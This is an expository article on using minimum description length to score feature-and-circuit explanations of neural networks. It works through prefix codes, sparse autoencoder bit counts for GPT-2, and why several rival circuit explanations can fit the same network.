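# Scoring feature-and-circuit explanations of neural networks by description length

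## Features, rules and code lengths

Description length measures how good an explanation is by adding the number of bits needed to write it down to the number needed to correct its errors. A lower total is better. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s to choose between models of data. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks, have begun to apply it to their own explanations. Many of these explanations consist of a list of features inside the network and the rules by which the features act on one another. Choosing the features and rules together, each to suit the other, leaves a lot of freedom, and more than one explanation will often fit the same network. Researchers hope that counting bits will penalize that freedom.

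### From activations to circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines its input numbers using weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training. The results are the layer's activations for that input. In the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the activations at a given layer form a vector of 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word).

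One of those 768 numbers rarely means much to a person by itself, so researchers look for *features*. A feature is a quantity read from the activations that is meant to represent one concept, such as "this text is in French". It usually corresponds to a direction in activation space, and its activity on an input is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap only a little and few of them are active at once, which researchers call superposition. Under superposition, a single neuron takes part in many features, so researchers need a separate search to find the directions.

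The usual tool for that search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that learns to reconstruct activations from a few features out of a large set. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list z of feature activities, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activity by that feature's direction and sums the results to give a reconstruction x̂. The list of directions is the dictionary, D is its size, and L0 is the average number of features active on one input. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) describe an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on a given token. They add that the features an SAE finds are not guaranteed to be the true factors behind the activations.

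Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss small, on average over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of the feature activities multiplied by λ, which the researcher sets to weight activity against error. If two features with activities 2 and 0.5 rebuild an activation with a squared error of 0.04, and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Penalizing L0 directly would be more natural, but L0 is a count, so it changes in whole steps and provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers use sparsity as a stand-in for how well people can understand the features. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that nobody can train on understandability directly, because ratings from people or from other models are not differentiable and are often expensive to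 collect.

That formula includes neither the size of the dictionary nor any relation between features. Describing relations requires rules. A *rule* is a statement of how some features determine later features or the output. Suppose one feature is active on opening quotation marks and another on closing ones. One rule might be that a third feature, "inside a quotation", is active whenever an opening mark has appeared with no closing mark after it. Another might be that "inside a quotation" raises the probability that the next token is a closing mark. A set of linked rules is a *circuit*, and the features and rules together make up an *explanation*. The *residual* is whatever the explanation gets wrong about the network's activations or outputs. For example, if the network's "inside a quotation" feature is also weakly active inside parentheses, that activity is part of the residual.

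Even in this small example, a researcher could drop the third feature and write one longer rule that leads from the two kinds of quotation mark straight to the output. The explanation would then have one fewer feature but a more complex rule. Deciding whether that is worthwhile requires measuring features and rules in a common unit, and bits are the obvious choice.

### Codes and probabilities

A description length is the number of bits needed to send something under a code fixed beforehand. Picture a sender and a receiver who want to keep a record of which feature is active on each input, in a toy case where exactly one of four features, a, b, c and d, is active every time. They could use the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11, at two bits each. But if a is active half of the time, b a quarter of the time, and c and d an eighth of the time each, they can do better:

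| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits | 2 to the power −length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| c | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| d | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

This is a *prefix code*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. The receiver can therefore split a string of bits into codewords without separators between them. For example, 0100111 splits only into 0, 10, 0, 111, which means a, b, a, d. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that without some such property, the sender would need a comma between codewords, which would add a third symbol to the binary alphabet.

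In any prefix code, the quantities in the last column of the table add up to at most 1. This is called the *Kraft inequality*. The code above reaches this limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Cutting the codeword for d to two bits would raise the sum to 1.125, so no prefix code can have those lengths. A shorter codeword for d would therefore require a longer one for something else.

Every probability distribution has a corresponding prefix code, in which the codeword for an outcome of probability P is −log₂ P bits long, and every prefix code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. In the table, the codewords for c and d are 3 bits long, which corresponds to a probability of 1/8. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. Most of these lengths are not whole numbers, but Grünwald ignores the rounding because it adds at most one bit to a long message encoded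 as a single block.

The average length of this code is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per input. This equals the *entropy* of the distribution, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over all outcomes. No prefix code has a lower average length when the outcomes occur with those probabilities. A code built for the wrong probabilities uses more bits on average. If all four features are equally common, the code in the table averages 2.25 bits, more than the plain two-bit code.

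The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, because afterwards anyone can devise a code that represents that exact dataset with the single bit "1". Grünwald shows that a code fixed beforehand can shorten at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all binary strings of a given length by more than k bits. The chance that such a code shortens a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. This bound makes a bit count attractive as a guard against explanations that fit by accident.

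### The two-part code

The minimum description length (MDL) principle uses these facts to choose between hypotheses. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model assumed to have produced it, and he proposed picking the model that makes this number smallest. This single criterion selects both the whole-number parameters that fix the model's structure and the real-valued parameters within it. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) is the standard account of the work that grew out of this idea.

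In its simplest version the sender transmits a message in two parts, first a hypothesis H and then the data with the help of H. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(data | H)

where L is a length in bits and the bar means "given that the receiver already has". If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to possible data, the second part costs −log₂ P(data | H). Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curves through points on a graph. Some polynomial will pass exactly through any set of points if its degree is high enough, but stating all its coefficients is expensive. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves large errors to correct. The smallest total usually belongs to something in between.

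In a record of 40 inputs, suppose feature a was active 20 times, b 10 times, and c and d 5 times each. One hypothesis is that all four features are equally likely. It has no numbers to state, so the total is 40 × 2 = 80 bits. A second hypothesis uses the observed frequencies, which shortens the record to 40 × 1.75 = 70 bits, but the receiver needs those frequencies first. Stating them takes three counts between 0 and 40 (the fourth follows from them), each log₂ 41 or about 5.4 bits long. This adds 16 bits, so the total is 86 bits, which is longer than under equal likelihood. With 1,000 inputs in the same proportions, equal likelihood takes 2,000 bits, while the second hypothesis takes 1,750 for the record and 30 for the counts, or 1,780 in total. Using the observed frequencies saves 0.25 bits per input in both cases, but only the longer record has enough inputs for the saving to exceed the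 length of the counts.

For a feature-and-circuit explanation the hypothesis consists of features and rules, so the first part of the message splits in two and the score becomes

**L(features) + L(rules | features) + L(residual | features, rules)**

The first term counts the bits needed to describe the dictionary. If the receiver has to recover activations on particular inputs, it also counts the bits for the activity, on each input, of every feature that no rule determines. The second term covers which features act on which, and any numbers in the rules. It is conditional on the features because a receiver who already has the dictionary can look up a feature by its number. Identifying one of 25,000 features this way takes log₂ 25,000, or about 14.6 bits, so a rule need not repeat the feature's direction of 768 numbers. The third term covers corrections, and its size always depends on the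 explanation being scored. In MDL, noise is whatever the current hypothesis fails to compress, and Grünwald remarks that nobody can rule out that some other hypothesis would compress it very well.

Grünwald acknowledges a weakness in the two-part code. He sees only one reasonable code for the data given a hypothesis, the one with length −log₂ P, but many for the hypothesis itself, and the same hypothesis can be long under one and short under another. He calls this version of MDL "crude" when the researcher simply picks a code for hypotheses that looks sensible. A score for features and circuits has this problem twice, because someone must choose one code for the features and another for the rules.

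### What the explanation has to compress

Rissanen's data were a time series, so it was clear what the message had to reproduce. For a neural network, the message could reproduce at least three things: the network's activations on some dataset, its input-output behaviour, or its weights. Published scores differ in which of these they use.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use SAEs to compress a network's activations. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who will accept them to within some tolerance. The sender transmits the feature activities z and the SAE's decoder, and the description length is the total number of bits in the two. The bits for z grow with the number of inputs while the bits for the decoder do not, so on a large dataset z accounts for most of the description length. Among SAEs that meet the tolerance, the best is the one with the shortest description. The message contains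 no rules and no bits for the residual, which only has to stay within the tolerance.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat the network's input-output behaviour as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. They add the complexity of the explanation to the amount of correction it needs to match the behaviour. They observe that an interpretability researcher, unlike a statistician with noisy measurements, has full access to the network and can check the match directly. So they, too, turn the sum into a constrained problem: find the least complex explanation that stays faithful up to a chosen threshold. Because an explanation can produce the right outputs by steps unrelated to the network's own, they also require it to contain enough detail to rebuild, within a tolerance, each component it is meant to explain.

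Other work starts from the network's weights. Gauderis and colleagues cite one example, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues published in 2025 with the stated aim of minimising "mechanistic description length". Methods of this family split the weights into *parameter components*, weight vectors that sum to the weights of the whole network and are each proposed as a single mechanism. The unit of explanation is therefore a part of the weights, whereas an SAE feature is a direction in the network's activations.

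The choice of target can reverse a ranking. For example, in a hypothetical network as wide as GPT-2, an early layer marks French text along one direction, but no later layer uses the mark. Two explanations of this network differ only in whether they include a "French" feature. At 8 bits per number, stating the direction takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits.

Suppose first that the target is the activations on 10,000 inputs, half of them French. The explanation with the feature uses one more bit per input to record whether the feature is active, which brings the feature's total to 16,144 bits. The explanation without it has to correct an error that is spread over many of the 768 numbers and that it has no short way to describe. If this takes 5 bits per input, the corrections total 50,000 bits, so including the feature is clearly right. On only 1,000 inputs it would be wrong, because the feature would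 take 7,144 bits and the corrections only 5,000. Now let the target be the network's outputs. Leaving the feature out causes no errors, because nothing downstream depends on it, so including it makes the explanation at least 6,144 bits longer without any benefit. If the target is the weights, the explanation has to account for the part of the early layer that produces the mark, whether or not any later layer uses it, so ignoring the feature leaves an error to correct. The same is true of weights that play no part on any of the 10,000 inputs, which require no bits under the other two targets.

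These verdicts are all correct answers to different questions about the network. A claim that one explanation is shorter than another has no definite meaning until someone specifies the target.

Once the target is fixed, two questions remain about the score. The first is whether the total accounts for the joint choice of dictionary and circuit. If someone tries many dictionaries and circuits and keeps the best-fitting pair, the bits needed to state that pair should outweigh the bits an accidental fit saves on the residual. The second is whether the total ranks explanations better than a reconstruction-plus-sparsity loss, which SAE researchers already compute and which is itself a code length under certain assumptions.

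## Why choosing features and rules together is risky

An explanation can match a network perfectly and still be wrong, because other explanations may match it equally well. For very small networks, researchers can list the candidate explanations and count how many fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. They tested whether existing interpretability standards would single out one explanation. Usually many explanations met the standards, and in the larger networks hundreds of thousands did.

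### Two ways to search a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation of this network specifies which logic gates compute the answer from the inputs, and which neurons carry each gate's value. Each gate's value is a feature, and the gate that computes it from earlier values is a rule.

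One way to search is to find the relevant part of the network before working out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They call each of these a circuit, although it has no rules yet. They then worked through each subnetwork layer by layer to find its rules. For every neuron, they chose a threshold, counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looked for a gate that produces these values from those of the neurons feeding into it. On average, 535.8 complete sets of thresholds and gates worked for each subnetwork, or 45,543 in all. The true number is higher because the search ignored features spread over several neurons.

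The other way is to write down an algorithm first and then look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. An *interchange intervention* tests whether the neurons match the algorithm. For example, the algorithm "(A or B) and not (A and B)" computes XOR from two intermediate values. On inputs 1 and 1, "A or B" is 1, "not (A and B)" is 0, and the output is 0. If we replace "not (A and B)" with 1, its value on inputs 0 and 1, the algorithm's output changes to 1. If the same swap in the neurons that supposedly hold this value also changes the network's output to 1, the network and the algorithm agree on this test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which they agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network, and both reached 100%. In total, they found 159 ways to place the two algorithms among the neurons.

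They also describe a second XOR network in more detail and give averages over many networks:

| | First XOR network | Second XOR network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetworks with no error | 85 | 59 | 52.3 |
| Sets of thresholds and gates that fit | 45,543 | 114,230 | 107,000 |
| Algorithms with 100% intervention accuracy | 2 of 2 tried | 4 of 56 tried | 2.7 |
| Ways to place those algorithms | 159 | 12 | 9.9 |

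The intervention test removes most of the candidates but rarely leaves only one. Part of the difference in the number of candidates is because the algorithm search allowed fewer kinds of gate.

### How a rule can make up for a different feature

The counts are so high because a change in a feature can often be offset by a change in a rule. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of thresholds and gates for one subnetwork of the second XOR network. Call the two neurons in its last hidden layer P and Q. The thresholds in the list show where their activations lie:

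| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | between 0.151 and 0.397 | between 0.777 and 0.987 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher sets P's threshold at 0.151. P is then 1 when the inputs are equal, and the rule for the output is "not P". This explanation doesn't use Q. Another researcher sets P's threshold at 0.397 and Q's at 0.987. P is then 1 only when both inputs are 1, and Q is 1 when the inputs differ. The output now equals Q, and P has no effect on it. Both explanations give the right output for all four pairs of inputs, but the first gets it from P and the second from Q.

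Some of the freedom would remain even if the thresholds were fixed. In both explanations, one neuron in the layer below is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and another is 1 only when both inputs are 0. With Q's threshold at 0.777, the rule for Q could be "copy the first of these neurons" or "the first or the second". These rules give the same result on every input, because they differ only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0.

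The totals somewhat overstate the variety. Of the four algorithms that pass the intervention test in this network, two are the same formula with the 0s and 1s of both intermediate values swapped, and they use the same neurons. The other two include a redundant step. Yet even for the simplest formula, "A or B" could be located in either of two neurons in the first hidden layer.

A network this small has only four distinct inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to account for. In these experiments, the problem got worse as networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts with a subnetwork, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that starts with an algorithm. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped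 at about four gates.

Exhaustive search is impossible in a large language model, so the evidence there is less direct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that non-uniqueness persists in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models and finds that rival circuits are common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two automated methods for finding circuits in five models. For the same task, the attention heads and other components selected by the two methods overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. One method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Both methods only approximate each component's importance,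 so some of the disagreement between them may be error, but a researcher who used only one method would not have seen that disagreement.

### When the map to features is unrestricted

A threshold on a single neuron is a narrow definition of a feature. Larger networks usually spread information over many neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map* to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates represent the algorithm's variables. The map must be reversible so that a researcher can swap one coordinate and convert the result back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, consistent with the idea that features are directions.

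Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that some map will then align any network with any algorithm that solves the same task, and that the two will agree on every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
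- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show, for example, that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision, but they acknowledge that the third can in theory fail in language models with large vocabularies.

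The second assumption, that every input produces distinct activations, helps explain the result, because a complicated enough map can then act as a lookup table. It recovers the input from the activations, computes the algorithm's value at that step, and writes it into a coordinate. The third assumption guarantees that, after a swap, the altered coordinates can correspond to activations that produce the required output. The algorithm is therefore in the map, and the network only has to keep inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

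To see what training does find, Sutter and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification. A model reads a text such as "Ana and Ben went out. Ben gave the keys to" and has to continue with "Ana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tried to align the algorithm with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, using linear maps and neural networks of various depths.

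The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect intervention accuracy at every stage of training, including before the first step, when the weights were random. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet the algorithm aligned with them too, perfectly before training and somewhat less well after. These cases are more troubling than the theorem because the theorem assumes a network that solves the task. A model with random weights has not learned how to identify indirect objects, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

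The map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. In a separate task, where a small network compared pairs of vectors, one candidate algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to fit it. When they cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, a map could reach 99% accuracy on those examples.

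Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy that roughly followed the language model's own performance and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues see the appeal of requiring linear maps for this reason, but they say they cannot justify the requirement formally. They also cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. A rule that all features are linear would exclude some true features along with the lookup tables.

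### Which directions to choose

Even if all features are directions, someone still has to decide which ones to put in the dictionary. SAE researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would settle this by converging on the network's true features, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and cannot be broken down into smaller features.

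In one study, researchers trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one that is active on the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so the small dictionaries were missing information that the larger ones captured.

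The large dictionaries have a different flaw in that many of their features combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second SAE to rebuild each of the 49,152 feature directions of one large SAE from a few simpler directions. About four were usually enough for a recognisable breakdown. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that include science, famous people and Germany. When they gave a language model descriptions of such parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The breakdown is far from exact, since the simpler directions account for only 55% of the variance in the originals.

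Leask and colleagues illustrate the cause with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every input. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours it because only one feature is active on each input.

The choice of dictionary also changes the rules. If the network treats blue squares specially, the rule needs only one feature from the dictionary of nine, but two from the dictionary of six, "blue and square". If the network treats everything blue specially, the rule needs only one feature from the dictionary of six, but three from the dictionary of nine, "blue circle or blue square or blue triangle". A researcher who already has a rule in mind can choose the dictionary that makes it look simple. Feature splitting, where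 a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, offers the same opportunity.

SAEs may still find some stable structure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of a unique decomposition leaves SAE features underdetermined as mechanisms, but also cites evidence that the features of separately trained SAEs can occupy matching subspaces even when the individual features differ. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and did not test the largest SAEs. They advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

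### Why a better fit does not settle it

All 45,543 sets of thresholds and gates for the first XOR network reproduce its outputs without error. If the target is the network's outputs, every set has a residual of zero, so a score based only on the residual ranks them equally. More examples would not break the tie, because the network has only four distinct inputs and every set is right on all of them. Matching outputs are even weaker evidence about mechanism when comparing different networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes thirty recurrent networks that all compute parity perfectly, but whose smallest circuits contain two, three or four units.

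Interventions can distinguish some of the candidates. If the XOR subnetwork's output is "not P", changing Q should have no effect, and if the output copies Q, changing P should have none. Trying both changes might rule out both explanations. But agreement under intervention is also a kind of fit, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can achieve it for almost any algorithm. A stricter test of fit therefore helps only if the map is also limited in some way.

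The obvious way to limit the choice is to prefer simpler explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They question whether an explanation should be rejected because it has one more node than an entirely different one, and they report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singles out one explanation in their experiments. In the second XOR network, a preference for simplicity would rule out the two formulas with a redundant step, but it would not determine which of the two neurons holds "A or B", because naming either one takes the same number of bits.

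Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in an alignment map in return for better accuracy. They point out that researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the variable for itself, just as a powerful alignment map can learn the algorithm. One proposal, from Voita and Titov in 2020, was to judge probes by description length. Doing the same for alignment maps would at least measure a map's complexity and its errors in the same unit, bits, so that one could be weighed against the other.

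### Whether several explanations do any harm

It may not matter that an explanation has rivals. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, so two rival explanations could both be good. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The same view has come up in a dispute within interpretability. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can change a network's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which would give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way still allow prediction and control.

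The comparison with mechanics works only when the different explanations lead to the same conclusions for every use people have for them. The two accounts of P and Q do not, because they imply opposite choices about which neuron to change. An alignment map that fails on unfamiliar names is not harmless either, because it predicts well on the sentences used to build it but poorly on others.

The evidence on this point from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that circuits with different structures implement identical functions, which supports the pragmatic view. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured whether its own alternative circuits could replace one another and found that they could not. Rival circuits therefore have to be compared case by case, on the inputs and interventions that matter for the purpose. Either of two circuits may be enough for predicting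 a model's answers, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling one circuit needs to know about the other, because it may be able to produce the behaviour without the first.

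## Counting the bits for features

The usual starting point for L(features), the first term of the score, is the code that Ayonrinde and colleagues published in October 2024. In this code, the sender transmits the feature activities and the decoder.

### The bits for one token

Almost all features are inactive on any given token, so the sender lists only the active ones. Each entry in the list consists of the feature's number in the dictionary, which takes log₂ D bits, and its activity, which takes B bits. With L0 entries on average, this gives

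bits per token ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to the layer 8 SAE for GPT-2, one of twelve that Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released. L0 is 65 and D is 25,000. They set B to 7, which is an eight-bit number without its sign, because SAE activities are never negative. The feature's number takes 14.6 bits, so an entry takes 21.6 and the whole list 1,405. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. (Raw activations can be negative, so they really need the eighth bit, which would make it 6,144.)

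The formula gives a loose upper bound. About 950 of the 1,405 bits specify which features are active, and 302 of those are wasted on encoding which of the 65! possible orders the features are listed in, which the receiver doesn't need. Counting only the possible sets of 65 features out of 25,000 reduces the 950 bits to 648, and the total to about 1,100. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses this exact count in a similar code for a vision model.

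The formula also treats every feature as equally common and every activity level as equally likely. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this with a second version based on entropy. They round each feature's activities to a fixed precision, measure how often each value occurs, including zero, and add up the entropies of all the features. Encoding a feature that is zero on three quarters of tokens, and has each of two other values on an eighth of tokens, takes 1.06 bits per token. Features in the GPT-2 SAE are active much less often. If all 25,000 were equally common, each would be active on 0.26% of tokens, and recording whether it was active would take 0.026 bits per token. The total for all the features would be 652 bits per token, close to the exact count, and it is lower when some features are more common than others.

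This version assumes that the receiver already knows how often each value occurs. With 128 levels, that requires more than a hundred probabilities per feature, which Ayonrinde and colleagues do not count. Counting these probabilities would add about a sixth as many numbers as the dictionary contains.

### Choosing between SAEs

Reaching the same error with fewer active features usually takes a larger dictionary, so L0 and log₂ D pull in opposite directions. Ayonrinde and colleagues look for the best balance in five steps:

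1. Set a tolerance, the largest acceptable loss. This can be the reconstruction error, or the network's own prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train a range of SAEs that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the feature activities more and more coarsely, stopping when the loss would exceed the tolerance.
4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded activities and add them up.
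5. Keep the SAE with the smallest total.

On images of handwritten digits, they found that about 5 bits per activity were enough. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it requires training many SAEs to use one. They suggest that future work could include the entropy in the training loss instead.

The result depends on the tolerance, meaning how large an increase in prediction loss a researcher will accept. With Bloom's layer 8 SAE in place, GPT-2's loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45. A researcher can consider this SAE at a tolerance of 0.2 but has to reject it at 0.1, however few bits it needs. A reader of the forum version of Ayonrinde and colleagues' paper asked whether different SAEs might win at loose and strict tolerances. A co-author replied that he expected so if all features share the same precision, but that the team had not tested this rigorously.

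### A fairer comparison with raw activations

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that comparing 1,405 bits with 5,376 is somewhat unfair, because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations. A standard result on lossy compression relates the allowed error to the number of bits. If a number has variance σ² and the receiver accepts a mean squared error of δ, ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits are enough, provided the sender encodes long runs of numbers together. Fel and colleagues use the same formula in their score.

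Bloom's SAE leaves 7.43% of the variance unexplained. Sending the raw activations with that much error takes at most ½ log₂(1/0.0743), or 1.88 bits per number, which is 1,440 bits per token. The SAE's 1,405 bits are only slightly fewer. With the exact count of feature sets, the SAE needs about 1,100 bits, which saves a quarter. The published figures suggest a saving of almost three quarters. Even the saving of a quarter is uncertain, because 1,440 is an upper bound that ignores any correlation between the 768 numbers.

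### The one-hot figure

Ayonrinde and colleagues also calculate the description length for the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one row for every activation vector, so L0 is 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training sequences are 128 tokens long. They therefore set D to 50,257¹²⁸, the number of possible sequences, and report 13,993 bits per token.

Their own formula gives 2,006 bits, which is 1,999 for log₂ D (128 × 15.62) plus 7 for the activity. The published figure is instead 7 × 1,999. When a reader of the forum version couldn't reproduce it, one of Ayonrinde and colleagues confirmed that they had multiplied by 7, the number of bits in an activity. He added that even 1,999 bits would be more than the SAE needs, which is true if the SAE needs 1,405. But the correction reverses the order of the two extremes, one-hot coding and raw activations. One-hot coding takes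 by far the most bits in the published figures, but less than half as many as raw activations under the formula.

The 2,006 bits also come mostly from counting sequences that nobody will ever write. A dictionary with rows only for the activations in an actual dataset would have a far smaller D and a far shorter code. It would then need the fewest bits of any option, unless the score includes the bits needed to describe the rows.

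### What the dictionary costs

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their calculations, assuming that the dataset is large enough to make its share negligible. The GPT-2 SAE's dictionary has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, which at 7 bits per number comes to about 134 million bits. The SAE saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits per token, so the total saving exceeds the size of the dictionary after roughly 34,000 tokens. This comparison favors the SAE, because the SAE is lossy. Raw activations with the same error take 1,440 bits per token against the SAE's 1,100, and at that rate the saving takes about 400,000 tokens to match the size of the dictionary. Bloom trained the SAE on 300 million tokens. Spread over that many, the dictionary adds less than half a bit per token, so leaving it out makes no practical difference for this SAE.

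Instead of seven bits per number, Fel and colleagues choose ½ log₂ N bits for each free number in the dictionary, where N is the number of tokens. The precision grows with the data because quadrupling the number of tokens roughly halves the uncertainty in each estimated number, which makes one more bit worth sending. For 300 million tokens, this gives 14 bits per number. The GPT-2 dictionary would then take about 270 million bits, which is still less than one bit per token.

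Counting the bits for the dictionary predates SAEs. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) added up the bits for the data, the activities and the dictionary in models of image patches. They wanted to use the total to choose the size of the dictionary, which researchers had been setting by hand or by trial and error. They also required the total to be shorter than a raw description of the data, a check that any such code should pass.

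Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, similarly proposes defining a neural network's features as the simplest factorisation of its activations. Simplicity is measured by the information in the activities plus the information in the dictionary. The team tested this on synthetic 32-dimensional data with a known number of features. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information for dictionaries of different sizes, the best trade-offs came from dictionaries with the true number of features. They wrote that finding the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist.

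*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training loss that penalizes each dictionary entry in use by the largest activity it reaches on any input. This discourages unnecessary entries, but the penalty measures how strongly an entry is active, not how many bits its direction would take.

### A dictionary that memorises

The dictionary takes a constant number of bits to describe only if its size stays fixed as the dataset grows. But someone searching for the shortest message can choose a dictionary as large as the dataset.

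A dictionary could contain an exact copy of each of a billion activation vectors. Exactly one feature would then be active on each token, so L0 would be 1. The feature's index takes 30 bits and its activation strength takes 7, for a total of 37 bits per token. The only error is from rounding, so the dictionary passes any reasonable tolerance. By the one-token formula, its description is 38 times shorter than the SAE's, although the dictionary contains no information about the network except its activations.

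Charging for the rows removes the advantage. Each one costs 5,376 bits and serves a single token:

| Bits per token, for a billion tokens | Activities | Dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 1,405 | 0.1 | 1,405 |
| One row per activation | 37 | 5,376 | 5,413 |

The memorising dictionary now takes slightly more bits than having no dictionary, because the sender transmits every activation once as a row and must also specify which row belongs to which token.

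Less extreme dictionaries raise the same problem, because log₂ D penalizes size only weakly. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 features adds one bit to each entry in the list, so the larger SAE would need the same number of bits for activities as the smaller one if it brought L0 down from 65 to 62. Counting the bits for the additional 25,000 directions hardly changes this threshold when they are spread over 300 million tokens, but with only a million tokens, L0 would have to fall to 56. These bits matter more when the dictionary is large relative to the data, so a researcher who studies a narrow behaviour with few examples has the most reason to count them.

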